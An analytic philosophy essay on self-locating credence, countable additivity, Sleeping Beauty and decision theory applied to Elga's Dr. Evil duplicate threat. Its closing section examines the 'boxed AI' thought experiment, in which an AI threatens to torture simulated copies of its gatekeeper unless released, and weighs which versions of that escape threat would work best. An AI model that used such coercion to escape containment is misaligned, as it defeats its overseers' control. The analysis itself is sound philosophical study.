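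These credences violate *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Morgan is certain that she has some serial number, but her credences in the particular numbers sum to zero. Leslie's zeros don't violate the rule, because the values between one and two nanoseconds are too numerous to put in even an infinite list. Easwaran explains in *Why Countable Additivity?* that all theorists accept additivity for finite collections, and that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov extended it to infinite lists but not to larger collections. Much of the standard mathematics of probability depends on that extension.

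The statistician Bruno de Finetti would have sided with Morgan. Howson (2024) recounts in *Beyond finite additivity* that de Finetti rejected countable additivity because it forbids treating every ticket in an infinite lottery as equally likely to win, which he thought a person could reasonably want to do. Weatherson calls this a decent argument, but then makes Morgan's position worse.

Dr. Evil adds that he has made all the Morgans immortal. Every fifty years he wipes their memories and returns them to the state they were in when he duplicated them. He writes the number of times he has done this on each woman's right leg, again in invisible ink. Every fifty-year stretch of every Morgan's life feels the same, so the principle applies to all of them. Morgan wonders how likely it is that the number on her left leg, L, is at least as high as the number on her right leg, R.

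She first supposes that L is 57. Then L is at least as high as R only if R is one of the 58 numbers from 0 to 57. Infinitely many other values of R are equally likely, so the probability is zero. The same reasoning works for any value of L.

Then she supposes that R is 68. L is less than R only if it is one of the 68 numbers from 0 to 67, while infinitely many values of L are 68 or higher. The probability that L is at least as high as R is therefore 1, as it would be for any other value of R.

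So before she looks at either leg, Morgan knows that seeing her left number would make her certain that R is higher, and that seeing her right number would make her certain that it isn't. This leads to a contradiction only if she also accepts *conglomerability*, the principle that if something has the same probability on every one of a set of mutually exclusive suppositions that cover all the possibilities, it has that probability overall. Weatherson says that treating this principle as always valid amounts to accepting countable additivity, which Morgan has already given up.

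Weatherson finds conglomerability more plausible than Elga's principle, and takes the conflict between them as good evidence against Elga. That seems fair. If a person knows that she would become certain of something whatever her left number turned out to be, it is hard to see why she should look at the number before becoming certain. To resolve the conflict, Weatherson gives Morgan an imprecise credence that L is at least as high as R, with an upper end that would rise towards 1 the higher L turned out to be.

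### Taking Morgan's money

Weatherson includes a dialogue between Charybdis and Scylla about whether one could exploit Morgan's beliefs. Charybdis proposes to sell Morgan a bet that pays €1 if L is at least as high as R. Suppose Morgan pays 40 cents. Charybdis then tells her what L is. Morgan becomes certain that the bet will lose and gladly sells it back for 20 cents, losing 20 cents overall. If Morgan would pay nothing for the first bet, Charybdis will sell her the opposite bet, for which she should pay €1. Charybdis will then tell her what R is and buy the bet back for 50 cents.

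Scylla replies that Morgan might refuse both bets. Charybdis objects that Morgan would then be turning down a sure gain, since one of the two bets must pay €1. Scylla answers that Morgan would take the gain if someone offered her both bets together, but Charybdis offers them separately. Even if Morgan does something foolish with her money, her credences may not be at fault. She might, for example, wrongly believe that she can buy the same bet more cheaply elsewhere.

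Scylla mainly replies that clever bookmakers can exploit almost any immortal. She cites the philosopher Vann McGee's proof that a set of bets can guarantee a loss for anyone who places no upper limit on how good or bad things could be for her and who leaves open infinitely many ways the world might be. Scylla and Charybdis both meet these conditions. If sensible immortals can lose money in this way, Morgan's losses don't show that her beliefs are worse than theirs.

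McGee's result is less helpful against a group of bettors who risk only limited sums. Suppose two numbers are drawn from de Finetti's lottery and each of two people is shown one of them. Each sees a finite number and is certain that the hidden one is higher. Both will therefore stake a euro to win a cent that it is, and at least one of them must lose. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* uses a more elaborate version, with many people betting from one account, to show that any violation of countable additivity can expose a group to a sure collective loss. Even if each person is responsible only for her own bets, the two bettors reason identically and can both foresee that at least one of them will be wrong about something she considered certain.

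Morgan's beliefs can also make her indifferent to a free gift. Suppose someone offers her €1 divided by one more than her serial number, which would be €1 for the original, 50 cents for the first duplicate and about 33 cents for the next. Every Morgan would receive something. But for any given number, Morgan is certain that hers is higher, so the gift's expected value (its probability-weighted average payout) is zero to her, and she has no reason to prefer it to nothing. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, describes this sort of indifference, between an act and another that does better in every case, as a known result of giving up countable additivity. He also notes that the statistician Leonard Savage's famous axioms for rational choice yield probabilities that are only finitely additive, so Morgan's indifference doesn't violate every accepted standard of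 rationality.

### Odysseus and the die

Weatherson designs his last case to block the reply that Morgan's troubles come from the infinity of actual duplicates. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he is about to roll a fair die. If it lands on 6, he will torture Odysseus. Otherwise he will release him for the time being, make two duplicates of him as he was when he entered the room, and tell them the same story. He will then roll again. On a 6 he will torture both duplicates, and otherwise he will make two duplicates of each, and so on until he tortures someone. He will roll faster and faster, so that even infinitely many rolls would take a finite time. If no 6 ever comes, he will bring everyone back and torture them all.

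How worried should Odysseus be? He faces one roll of a fair die, so his chance of torture seems to be 1 in 6. The possibility that no 6 ever comes has a chance of zero and doesn't affect the figure. But he can also consider how many versions of himself there will be:

| Round in which a 6 comes up | People in all | People tortured | Share tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
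| 3 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 53% |

The share approaches one half but always stays above it, because each round contains one more person than all the earlier rounds together. If Odysseus splits his credence evenly among everyone in each case, his risk of torture is above 1 in 2 however many people there are.

According to Weatherson, the mistake is to infer that the risk is above one half overall because it is above one half given each possible total. This inference is a slightly stronger form of the one that misled Morgan, and someone who gives up countable additivity can't rely on it. Odysseus can say that his risk is 1 in 6 given any particular serial number and above 1 in 2 given any particular total, but he can't infer an overall risk from either fact.

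To see how his credences develop, number the original 1, the next two men 2 and 3, and so on, and suppose Odysseus learns that his number is below 8. He might think that he has a 1 in 7 chance of being the original. But the totals differ in how likely they are, and Weatherson counts eleven possible combinations of a man's number and the total. Elga's principle makes the credences equal within each column below, since the men in a column share a world, or a group of worlds that each contain all of them. The die fixes the proportions across the columns. The original has a 1 in 6 chance of being the only one, and if he isn't, there is again a 1 in 6 chance that the total stops at three. In units of 1/196, the results are:

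| Odysseus's number | 1 person in all | 3 people in all | 7 or more in all | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 6 | 5 | 25 | 36 |
| 2 | – | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | – | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 4, 5, 6 or 7, each | – | – | 25 | 25 |

Odysseus's credence in being the original is 36/196, or about 18%. If he knew only that his number was below 16, Weatherson's general formula would give about 10%, and for a number below 2,048 it would give about 0.24%. With no limit, his credence in being the original falls to zero, as does his credence in having any other particular number, so he violates countable additivity as Morgan does. He still favours the low numbers, though, because he considers himself more likely to be the original than to be any other particular man.

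Limiting the number of rounds removes the paradox. Suppose Dr. Evil stops after ten rolls and releases everyone if none of them is a 6. That outcome has only about a 16% chance, but it would leave 1,023 men in the world, far more than most other outcomes. If Odysseus weights each outcome by its chance and the number of men in it, as the table does, he should be about 67% confident that nobody faces torture. In the remaining 33% of cases, where some men do face torture, his risk is slightly over one half. His overall risk is 1 in 6, so the two ways of calculating agree.

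Without a limit, there is no reassuring outcome, because the chance that no 6 ever comes up is zero and Dr. Evil tortures everyone in that case anyway. Each round is 5/6 as likely as the one before but contains twice as many men, so the average number of men is infinite even though the actual number is almost certainly finite. Weatherson concludes that the mere possibility of infinitely many duplicates, even with probability zero, is enough to cause the problem.

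### Sleeping Beauty wakes too often

The philosopher Jacob Ross found a similar conflict in the Sleeping Beauty problem in 2010. *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (Weatherson, 2013) recounts his argument that the usual reasons for answering one third lead to a general rule. Beauty's credence in each hypothesis about how often she wakes should be proportional to the hypothesis's chance multiplied by the number of awakenings under it. In the original problem, heads gets ½ × 1 and tails gets ½ × 2, so her credence in heads is one third.

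Ross then changes the number of awakenings. With chance ½ Beauty wakes twice, with chance ¼ four times, with chance ⅛ eight times, and so on. Multiplying the chance by the number of awakenings gives 1 for every hypothesis, so Beauty must give infinitely many hypotheses the same credence, and no such credences can add up to 1. She wakes only finitely many times under each hypothesis, so a principle of indifference limited to finite numbers of awakenings still contributes to the problem. Ross concludes that Beauty faces a dilemma in which she can't be fully rational.

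Someone could keep Elga's principle and countable additivity in these two cases by first setting credences in the possible worlds according to their chances, then dividing each world's credence among the people or awakenings in it. Someone might use this method to answer one half in the original problem. It gives Odysseus a credence of about 24% that he is the original and about 62% that he faces torture. Strangely, if he then learned that he was the original, he should be about 69% confident that a fair die nobody had yet rolled would land on 6. The method also doesn't help Morgan, whose infinitely many duplicates all share one world.

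Weatherson took Ross's conflict seriously and tried to defend the answer of one third without the general rule. Ross replied in *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity* (2012) that the attempt failed, using an argument with the same structure as Morgan's. He also listed reasons to keep countable additivity: betting arguments support it, it follows from conglomerability, and it is important in scientific reasoning. In 2013 Weatherson conceded that his earlier argument contained an equivocation, but he offered new arguments.

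Weatherson's new approach shows what giving up indifference would allow. Suppose Beauty wakes only on Monday after heads, and on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday after tails. Ross's rule gives heads a credence of 1/4. Weatherson asks only that Beauty be 50% confident in heads whether she supposes this is her first awakening or her last. She could meet both conditions by giving 1/5 to Monday after heads, and 1/5, 2/5 and 1/5 to the three days after tails. These figures violate Elga's principle because they treat the three similar awakenings after tails unequally. Weatherson also leaves much open, since he gives no reason for Beauty to find Tuesday twice as likely as Monday or Wednesday after tails.

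### Whether every theory has this trouble

A defender of Elga can say that infinities cause paradoxes for everyone. McCutcheon (2014) argues in *This is the end, Beautiful friend* that Ross's premises ruin rational decision-making whatever one thinks about self-locating belief. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* supports the same conclusion with a story about two groups of scientists, Dull and Duller.

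In this story, a judge sentences Beauty to a series of unpleasant awakenings. Each group has already picked a number of awakenings by Ross's method, so the number is finite but its expected value is infinite. Beauty chooses Dull. The judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to Duller, and she accepts, since she has no reason to expect a higher number there. Then Dull reveals its number, say 64. Half of Duller's unknown number still has an infinite expected value, so Beauty will go back to Dull even if the judge doubles its number to 128. She ends up with twice the sentence she would have served by refusing both offers, and this would happen whatever number Dull revealed.

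This story depends on Beauty caring about every additional awakening without limit, not on how she divides her credence among awakenings. She is like a player in the St. Petersburg game, where a series of coin tosses can pay ever larger prizes and the expected value is infinite. Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that people with the preferences behind this game violate an infinite version of Savage's "sure thing" principle. The ordinary principle is that someone who would prefer an option whatever the answer to some question should also prefer it without knowing the answer. The infinite version is the counterpart of conglomerability in the theory of preference, and it too fails when the stakes have no upper limit.

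The defence answers Charybdis better than it answers the puzzle about Morgan's legs, because Morgan's two calculations diverge even if she doesn't care about money or anything else. De Finetti's lottery would cause her the same difficulty without any duplicates, but a person who accepts countable additivity can decline to treat all the tickets alike, whereas Elga requires Morgan to treat all her possible numbers alike. Theories that demand an even split over an infinite list share this problem, but many theories make no such demand.

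### A single duplicate

The PDF's letter alone creates none of these paradoxes. It involves only two people, so equal credence means one half each, which adds up to 1. The brain race doesn't create them either, as long as Dr. Evil knows that the number of brains has some upper limit, since neither side could build infinitely many. Elga could therefore restrict his principle to finite numbers of similar predicaments and still conclude that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident of being Dup.

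The restriction needs a justification, however, because Elga's argument from the coin toss applies to two people at a time. If Morgan tried to avoid her troubles by giving a credence of 1/2 to being the original, 1/4 to being the first duplicate, 1/8 to being the next and so on, Elga could pick any two of these women, suppose that Morgan is one of them, and argue that she should give the two equal credence. If that reasoning is good for Al and his duplicate, it is hard to see why it should fail for two Morgans merely because there are others. Elga would have to explain why it fails, or join de Finetti in rejecting countable additivity.

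Infinitely many duplicates may also be less fanciful than Morgan's story. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, notes that the universe contains infinitely many planets and stars on the cosmological theories then most favoured. If such a universe contains every possible arrangement of matter over and over, it contains infinitely many men like Dr. Evil, each reading a true letter about a duplicate. Pruss (2013), in *The Measure Problem*, raises the general problem of what to expect when infinitely many observers share one's state, and infinitely many of them will see something that infinitely many others will not.

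In that universe, the reader of the letter could pair each villain with the duplicate in the nearby laboratory. Given that he is in a particular pair, he should be 50% confident of being a duplicate. But he could also group each villain with two duplicates from different places, without leaving anyone out or using anyone twice, because there are infinitely many of both. Given that he is in a particular group of three, he should be 67% confident of being a duplicate. Elga's principle supports both calculations. Pairing by laboratory is surely more natural, since each letter concerns one particular villain and one particular duplicate, but the reader needs a reason beyond equal credence to prefer it.

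## Whether equal credence gives a reason to surrender

Even if Dr. Evil should be 50% confident of being Dup, whether he should surrender depends on how much he wants to destroy the Earth and how much he dreads the pain. Less obviously, it also depends on whether he cares who carries out the plan and who suffers for it.

### Weighing the plan against the torture

Elga gives no figures for the plan or the torture, so this simple model uses invented numbers and is only an illustration. Let V be the value of the plan to Dr. Evil, L his loss from torture, and p his credence that he is Dup. Surrendering counts as 0 whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup. He fears only for himself and wants to destroy the Earth himself, so somebody else's success would be worth nothing to him.

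If he is Dr. Evil and refuses to surrender, he launches the bomb and gains V. If he is Dup and refuses, he presses a useless button in the replica and the PDF tortures him, so he loses L. The expected value of refusing is therefore

(1 − p)V − pL.

Refusing is worth (1 − p)V − pL, so he should surrender when pL exceeds (1 − p)V. If V = 20, L = 30 and p = 1/2, refusing is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so he should surrender. The two terms are equal when p = V / (V + L), which is 0.4 with these numbers.

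Equal credence alone doesn't give the villain a reason to surrender. At p = 1/2, he should surrender only if L is greater than V, so a villain who values his plan at 20 and dreads the torture at only 15 should launch. Azhar and colleagues would allow him to be 90% sure that he is the original. Even if he dreads the torture at 30, he then weighs an expected gain of 18 against an expected loss of 3 and refuses to surrender. The PDF could make him surrender only by threatening a torture worse than 180, nine times the value of the plan.

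Doubts about the PDF's honesty matter too. If he is only 70% confident that Dup exists, his credence in being Dup is 35%, below 40%, so he should refuse. Surrender is the better choice only if he is more than 80% confident that the PDF has built a duplicate.

With N duplicates, equal credence gives p = N / (N + 1). Multiplying both sides of the test by N + 1 gives the rule that he should surrender when NL exceeds V. A threatener can therefore make up for a mild punishment by creating more duplicates. If L were 1, twenty-one duplicates would be enough.

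The brain race works similarly. Suppose N duplicates face torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil installs K brains that face the same torture for surrendering. Refusing leads to torture in N of his possible predicaments and to success in one, while surrendering leads to torture in K. If V is the value of success and L is the disvalue of torture, he should surrender when NL − V exceeds KL, or equivalently when N − K > V / L. With V = 20 and L = 30, the PDF needs only one more brain than Dr. Evil has.

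### A range instead of one half

Weatherson would let the reader of the letter have a range of credences that he is Dup, such as 0.2 to 0.8. If p is the probability that he is Dup, then with the same V and L, refusing is worth 20 − 50p, which is +10 if p is 0.2 and −20 if p is 0.8. So he should refuse according to some of his probability functions and surrender according to others.

His choice then depends on which rule he uses to act on a range of credences. A permissive rule allows any act that comes out best on at least one of his probability functions, so he may refuse or surrender. Under the cautious rule, which came up as a defence against Elga's two bets, he chooses the act whose lowest expected value is highest. That value is −20 for refusing and 0 for surrendering, so he should surrender. An imprecise credence therefore frees him from the threat only if he also has a reason to prefer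 the permissive rule. Weatherson's remark that ignorance about identity gives little or no guidance fits the permissive rule better, but the cautious rule was the stronger answer to the bets.

The width of the range also matters. If it runs from 0.4 to 0.6, refusing is worth 0 at best and −10 at worst, so he has nothing to gain by it. If it runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the PDF can make surrender the better choice on all his functions by raising L above 80. If it runs from 0 to 1, no torture is bad enough to do this, because one of his functions assigns zero credence to his being Dup. Yet under the cautious rule he would have to surrender even to avoid a pinprick, because another function assigns credence 1 to it. Both results are unattractive, which is a reason to doubt that his range should be so wide.

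### When the other man must choose the same way

So far Dr. Evil has cared only about his own success. Suppose instead that he wants the Earth destroyed whoever he turns out to be. If he is Dup, he has no bomb but hopes that the man on the moon will launch one. He still fears torture only for himself.

The two men reason identically from the same state, and this now matters to him. If one surrenders, so does the other, so they make *linked choices*. Philosophers disagree about whether he may take this into account.

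*Causal decision theory* counts only the effects of his own act. Suppose he is Dup, and let s be the probability that the original launches. Dup can't influence the original, so he gets sV − L if he refuses and sV if he surrenders. Refusing therefore leaves him worse off by L. If he is the original, refusing gains him V. Weighting the two cases by his credences gives an expected gain from refusing of (1 − p)V − pL, as before, so he should surrender.

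*Evidential decision theory* treats his choice as a sign of what the original does. If he refuses, he can be sure that the original launches too, whichever man he is. He then gets V for certain and runs a risk p of losing L. If he surrenders, so does the original, and he gets nothing. Refusing is therefore worth

V − pL.

At p = 1/2, he should surrender only if L exceeds 2V = 40. With L at 30, refusing is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so he refuses.

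The two calculations differ only in how they treat s. The causal reasoner holds it fixed while he compares his options, and the evidential reasoner sets it at 1 if he refuses and 0 if he surrenders. An evidentialist can object that the causal reasoner gives weight to a case he knows is impossible, in which Dup surrenders and the original launches. A causalist can reply that if the reader is Dup, he will be tortured for pressing a button that does nothing. Both points seem fair, and the Dr. Evil story gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

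The link doesn't have to be perfect to matter. Suppose that if he is Dup, the original makes the same choice with probability r. At p = 1/2, refusing is worth 10 + 10(2r − 1) − 15. This is −5 when r is 1/2, the same value as for the causal reasoner, and +5 when r is 1. An evidential reasoner should refuse if r is above 75%, so a little random noise in the two brains wouldn't change his decision.

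The theories also differ on how much adding duplicates helps the PDF. Enough duplicates would always make a causal villain surrender, but an evidential villain with N duplicates surrenders when L exceeds V × (N + 1) / N. This threshold falls towards V as N grows but never reaches it. With L at 30 and V at 20, he is indifferent at two duplicates and surrenders at three. If L were 20 or less, he would hold out against any finite number.

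### Whose suffering counts

The table covers other ways the villain's concerns can change. For each, it gives the condition for surrender with one duplicate and equal credence, and the verdict when V = 20 and L = 30.

| What he cares about | Causal reasoning | Evidential reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| His own torture and his own success | L > V: surrender | L > V: surrender |
| His own torture, and the plan whoever he is | L > V: surrender | L > 2V: refuse |
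| Torture of either man, and the plan whoever he is | L > V: surrender | L > V: surrender |
| The plan alone | Never: refuse | Never: refuse |

In the first row, the two theories agree because he doesn't care what the other man achieves or suffers, so news about the other man's choice doesn't matter to him. In the last row, torture doesn't count, so he loses nothing by refusing to surrender if he is Dup. He will launch unless he is certain that he is Dup.

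In the third row, an evidential villain who minds torture equally whoever suffers it reasons that if he refuses, the plan succeeds and Dup suffers, which is worth V − L whatever his credence p. Surprisingly, he would surrender even if he were 90% sure that he was the original. The threat is then an ordinary hostage threat, because someone he cares about will suffer if he refuses, whichever of the two he is.

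For a causal villain with the same concerns, the decision does depend on p. If he is the original, his act launches the bomb but makes no difference to what happens to Dup. If he is Dup, his act only brings torture on himself. At p = 1/2 he reaches the same verdict as the evidential villain, but if he is 90% confident that he is the original, he refuses to surrender.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies agreements of this kind in general. It starts with Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Evidential reasoners take only the opaque box, while causal reasoners normally take both because their choice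 can no longer affect the contents.

But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating her, so she can't be sure she isn't the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. With a credence of one half in each possibility, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. So a causal reasoner who is unsure whether she is the simulation can take one box too. Cooper and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, suitable self-locating credences let causal reasoners follow whatever policy an evidential reasoner would have judged best in advance. They also find cases where no reasonable credences do this, such as when a tiny change in the agent's policy abruptly changes another party's behaviour.

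The third row of the table shows the same pattern on a small scale. Someone who cared about the plan and all N duplicates, and chose a policy for everyone in advance, would value refusal at V − NL. A causal reasoner who gives equal credence to each predicament values it at (V − NL) / (N + 1), which is smaller in magnitude but always has the same sign.

This doesn't justify a selfish villain's surrender, however. In the model of Cooper and colleagues, the agent has a single measure of success whether she is real or simulated, so the simulated person wants the real one to get the million. A selfish simulation would have no reason to fill a box it will never open. Before the copying, a selfish Dr. Evil would have wanted his future self to launch, since the PDF can torture only someone else. His surrender after reading the letter depends entirely on his new doubt about who he is.

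### Deciding without asking who one is

Since p disappears for a villain who cares equally about both men, one might hope to do without self-locating credences altogether. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011) proposes a way to do this, using only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, the agent's goals, and the links between the choices of different copies.

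He illustrates it with Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose the price is x pounds and she wants the money for some cause. After heads she loses x once, and after tails she gains 1 − x twice. A policy of buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below about 67 pence. If she instead cares about the average gain per awakening, the tails gain counts only once. The policy is then worth ½ − x, and she should pay no more than 50 pence.

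These are the prices one would expect from people who answer one third and one half to the question about heads. But Beauty has used only the coin's chance, and the prices differ because of how she adds up the gains of her two awakenings. Armstrong also points out that an evidential reasoner with a halfer's credences generally acts like a causal reasoner with a thirder's. An observer couldn't tell which beliefs they had from their purchases alone.

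The theory clearly determines what an unselfish Dr. Evil should do. If only the plan matters to him, refusal is worth 20 and he launches. If he adds up both men's suffering, refusal is worth 20 − 30 = −10 and he surrenders. If he averages their suffering, refusal is worth 20 − 15 = +5 and he launches. Refusal was also worth +5 to the evidential villain who feared only for himself and was 50% confident of being Dup. Counting each man's pain at half weight therefore has the same effect on his choice as being unsure which man he is. We would expect this if Adlam is right that such credences only restate what a person cares about.

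To justify his use of linked choices, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if it would be made true by both agents believing it. For exact copies, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" is not, because two copies who both believed it would still reason the same way and decide alike. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would also accept it, then maximizes expected value assuming the linking holds.

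A causal reasoner will suspect that this is evidential decision theory under another name. Armstrong replies that even causal reasoners would want to prescribe such behaviour to others, including their own future copies. This is a good answer for someone who cares about those copies, but a weaker one for the selfish Dr. Evil, who cared nothing for duplicates before the letter and would gladly have adopted a policy of refusing to surrender. Armstrong's principle that agents can commit themselves to future decisions doesn't cover future copies with different preferences, and he counts selfish copies among these.

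Selfish copies can think the same thoughts and still want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Dr. Evil and Dup both think "Spare me", and each wants a different man spared. Since their choices are linked, only two outcomes are possible:

| | Dr. Evil gets | Dup gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | +20 | −30 |
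| Both surrender | 0 | 0 |

Dr. Evil does better in the first row and Dup in the second. Beauty's case has no such conflict, because after tails she gains or loses the same amount on the coupon at each awakening. Armstrong says his theory is incomplete without a fair or agreed method for dividing gains between agents who differ. He thinks identical agents don't need one, since neither can gain "in expectation" at the other's expense when they follow the same strategy. But if both villains refuse, one of them does gain at the other's expense. The reader of the letter can't work out what to expect without knowing how likely he is to be each man, which is the credence the theory was supposed to avoid.

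If we stipulate that the two men's interests count equally, refusing is worth −10 in total, and both should surrender, just as they should with equal credence. But a defiant villain who rejected equal credence would have no more reason to accept equal weights. Armstrong also distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish agent cares only about her own body, while a psychologically selfish one also values a lone copy of herself in a world where she doesn't exist. A physically selfish Beauty would pay up to 67 pence for the coupon, and a psychologically selfish one up to 50. The distinction doesn't help Dr. Evil, because neither kind of agent cares about a copy who exists alongside her, and he knows that Dup exists alongside him.

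Someone who keeps self-locating credences must avoid counting the copies twice. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the PDF has built Dup, and Dr. Evil reasons evidentially and minds the torture of either man. Before the letter arrives, he would want everyone who reads it to refuse, since that is worth 20 − 0.6 × 30 = +2. When he reads it, he might give extra credence to worlds that contain more people in his state, as thirders usually do. The world with Dup contains two such people, so his credence in it rises from 60% to 75%. Refusing is now worth 20 − 0.75 × 30 = −2.5, and he surrenders. He has counted Dup twice, first in raising his credence that Dup exists and then in weighing Dup's suffering. Armstrong's theory avoids the reversal by keeping the probability at 60%.

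It doesn't follow that Dr. Evil's belief was wrong. According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, objections to revising one's credences in this way apply only to people who also reason evidentially and meet further conditions, most notably caring about others in the same situation. It would be odd if Dr. Evil had to change his opinion about whether the PDF had built a duplicate because he had come to care about duplicates. On this view, credences can rest on principles about belief alone, and if they lead to bad decisions, the fault may lie in how he acts on them.

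Armstrong would answer that the usual reasons for having a particular credence fail when there are copies. Someone who is well calibrated at 50% expects to be wrong half the time, but with copies this could mean in half of all the copies' judgements or in half of all the experiments. He also claims only that agents who follow his theory can secure certain gains, not that the theory is ideal. That is a reasonable limit for a theory of decisions, but after Dr. Evil has pressed the button and has nothing left to choose, he may still wonder who he is and how likely it is that the PDF is about to come through the door.

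## The boxed AI that threatens to simulate its gatekeeper

In 2010, a year before he proposed deciding such cases without self-locating credences, Stuart Armstrong described a threat much like the PDF's. The victim is Dave, the gatekeeper who decides whether to let an artificial intelligence out of its "box", a computer whose only link to the world is a text terminal. The AI has just failed to persuade Dave to release it, and he is about to leave when it makes a last attempt.

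The AI first tells its gatekeeper, Dave, that if he doesn't let it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. So far this is a threat against hostages. Dave has no doubt that he is the original, and if he doesn't care about the copies, he can ignore the threat.

The AI adds that it will start every copy in the exact situation Dave was in five minutes ago and replay his experiences since, so each copy will seem to be sitting at the terminal, reading the same threat. It will torture only the copies who then decide not to let it out. It then threatens Dave himself by asking, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?" Armstrong later added a note asking readers to consider the case where Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy.

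The essayist Scott Alexander retells the case as "simulation capture". In his version, the AI says that it is simulating a million conscious copies of its gatekeeper, who replies that he doesn't care about copies of himself. The AI explains that it made the copies five minutes ago, and that a million simulated men and one real man are all hearing this message. Alexander thinks that all of them, including the real one, will probably want to do what the AI says.

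The word "capture" comes from a more speculative idea, close to Tappenden's view that identical brains share one mind. If there can't be two copies of the same consciousness, the gatekeeper has a single stream of experience running in a million and one places. When the AI makes the simulated experiences slightly different, the stream splits, and 99.9999% of him ends up in the simulation. One of Alexander's readers objected that a replica on the moon would then immediately leave the man on Earth half as conscious, which is hard to believe. But the threat doesn't depend on this idea, since the gatekeeper's doubt about whether he is the original or a simulation would be enough.

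### Dave and Dr. Evil

| | Dr. Evil's letter | The boxed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | One | Several million (Armstrong) or one million (Alexander) |
| When the threatener makes them | Before sending the letter | After a refusal (Armstrong) or five minutes ago (Alexander) |
| Honesty of the threatener | Perfect, and the victim knows it | Doubtful, except in Armstrong's note |
| What the original's obedience does | Saves the Earth | Frees an AI that may be dangerous |

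If Dave believes that a million copies of him exist, Elga's principle implies a 1 in 1,000,001 chance that he is the original. Adlam would say that he can rationally stay confident that he is the original, however many copies there are. But anyone who accepts Elga's conclusion about one duplicate has no obvious reason to reject it for a million.

The last row of the table may affect how people judge the two cases. Elga's argument ends with a villain giving up his bomb, which few readers will regret. Dave's reasoning about who he is has the same form, but it could lead him to release something that kills everyone. That worse outcome doesn't show that the reasoning is faulty.

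### Whether Dave could be one of the copies

Dave can't rule out being a copy by arguing that the AI said it *will* create the copies if he refuses, so none exist yet. Every copy will read the same words and could argue the same way. A copy who did so would be wrong about the time as well as about who he is, as in Sebens and Carroll's example of a replica that the PDF will build next week.

The order of events also helps Dave because, in Armstrong's version, the AI makes copies only if the original has refused. If they are perfect copies who reason exactly as he did, they will refuse too. Anyone who lets the AI out is therefore the original, and the AI will never have to honour its offer to spare obedient copies.

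If Dave is a selfish causal reasoner, he has a reason to change his mind whether he plans to release the AI or refuse. If he is sure that he will release it, he should be sure that he is the original, who can refuse without being tortured. If he is sure that he will refuse, he should be almost sure that he is a copy and will be tortured for it. An evidential reasoner doesn't have this problem. He treats refusal as evidence that he faces torture and release as evidence that he doesn't, so he releases the AI if he dreads torture more than releasing it. Alexander's version also avoids the problem, because the copies exist whatever anyone decides, and this makes it the better threat.

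Dave might prefer to switch the machine off at once. If he is the original, that stops any simulated torture. If he is a copy, his switch does nothing, but the original thinks as he does and is about to switch off the real machine. How much a copy suffers before then depends on the speed of the simulation. If the original needs ten seconds, the AI would have to run each copy about three billion times faster than normal life to fit in a thousand years of torture. Replaying five minutes for each of a million copies takes less than ten years of simulated experience, whereas torturing them all for a thousand years takes a billion years. A boxed computer could therefore be powerful enough to make Dave doubt that he is the original but far too slow to carry out the threat.

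A more basic problem is that the AI doesn't know enough about Dave to copy him. It knows him only through a text terminal, and his typing can't contain everything he remembers about his childhood. Defenders of the threat reply that a copy doesn't have to be accurate. A simulated man would remember an invented childhood just as vividly, and he would have no original to compare himself with.

That is true, but Elga's principle then doesn't cover the case, because a million men, each with a different invented childhood, don't share a state with Dave or with one another. The AI would need a broader principle, like Bostrom's, and would then face Birch's objection to it. The objection also weakens Armstrong's note, because Dave has to rely on his memory of how people designed the AI to know that it is trustworthy. The threat works much better if the AI has a detailed scan of Dave's brain.

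The threat would also work better against a gatekeeper that was a computer program. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that people routinely test and simulate AI agents, and that the agents can't tell this from real use. Such an agent could have a fairly complete picture of the world, including that people run these simulations, and still justifiably wonder whether it is in one. A threatener would need only the agent's code and inputs to copy it.

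Some readers of Armstrong's case doubt that a program could feel anything. If simulations have no experiences, Dave can tell that he isn't one because he has experiences. But few people can justifiably be certain that simulations have none, so Dave would do better to treat his doubt about conscious programs as one more reason to think that the AI probably hasn't made any copies.

### Whether refusing would matter

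Dave's copies are in danger only if the AI would actually torture them. Once Dave has refused, torturing them would use computing time without opening the box. Dave also couldn't check whether the torture was happening, so a bluff would frighten him just as much and take less computation. The AI could claim to have committed itself in advance to carrying out the threat, but Dave would need a reason to believe this.

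Armstrong's note gives the reason, if "trustworthy" means that the AI always does what it says. If the word instead means that the AI is benevolent, Dave would have to ask why a benevolent AI thinks its freedom is worth such a threat, and he might conclude that letting it out is best for everyone. If he knows only that the AI is honest, the threat is good evidence that it would be dangerous outside.

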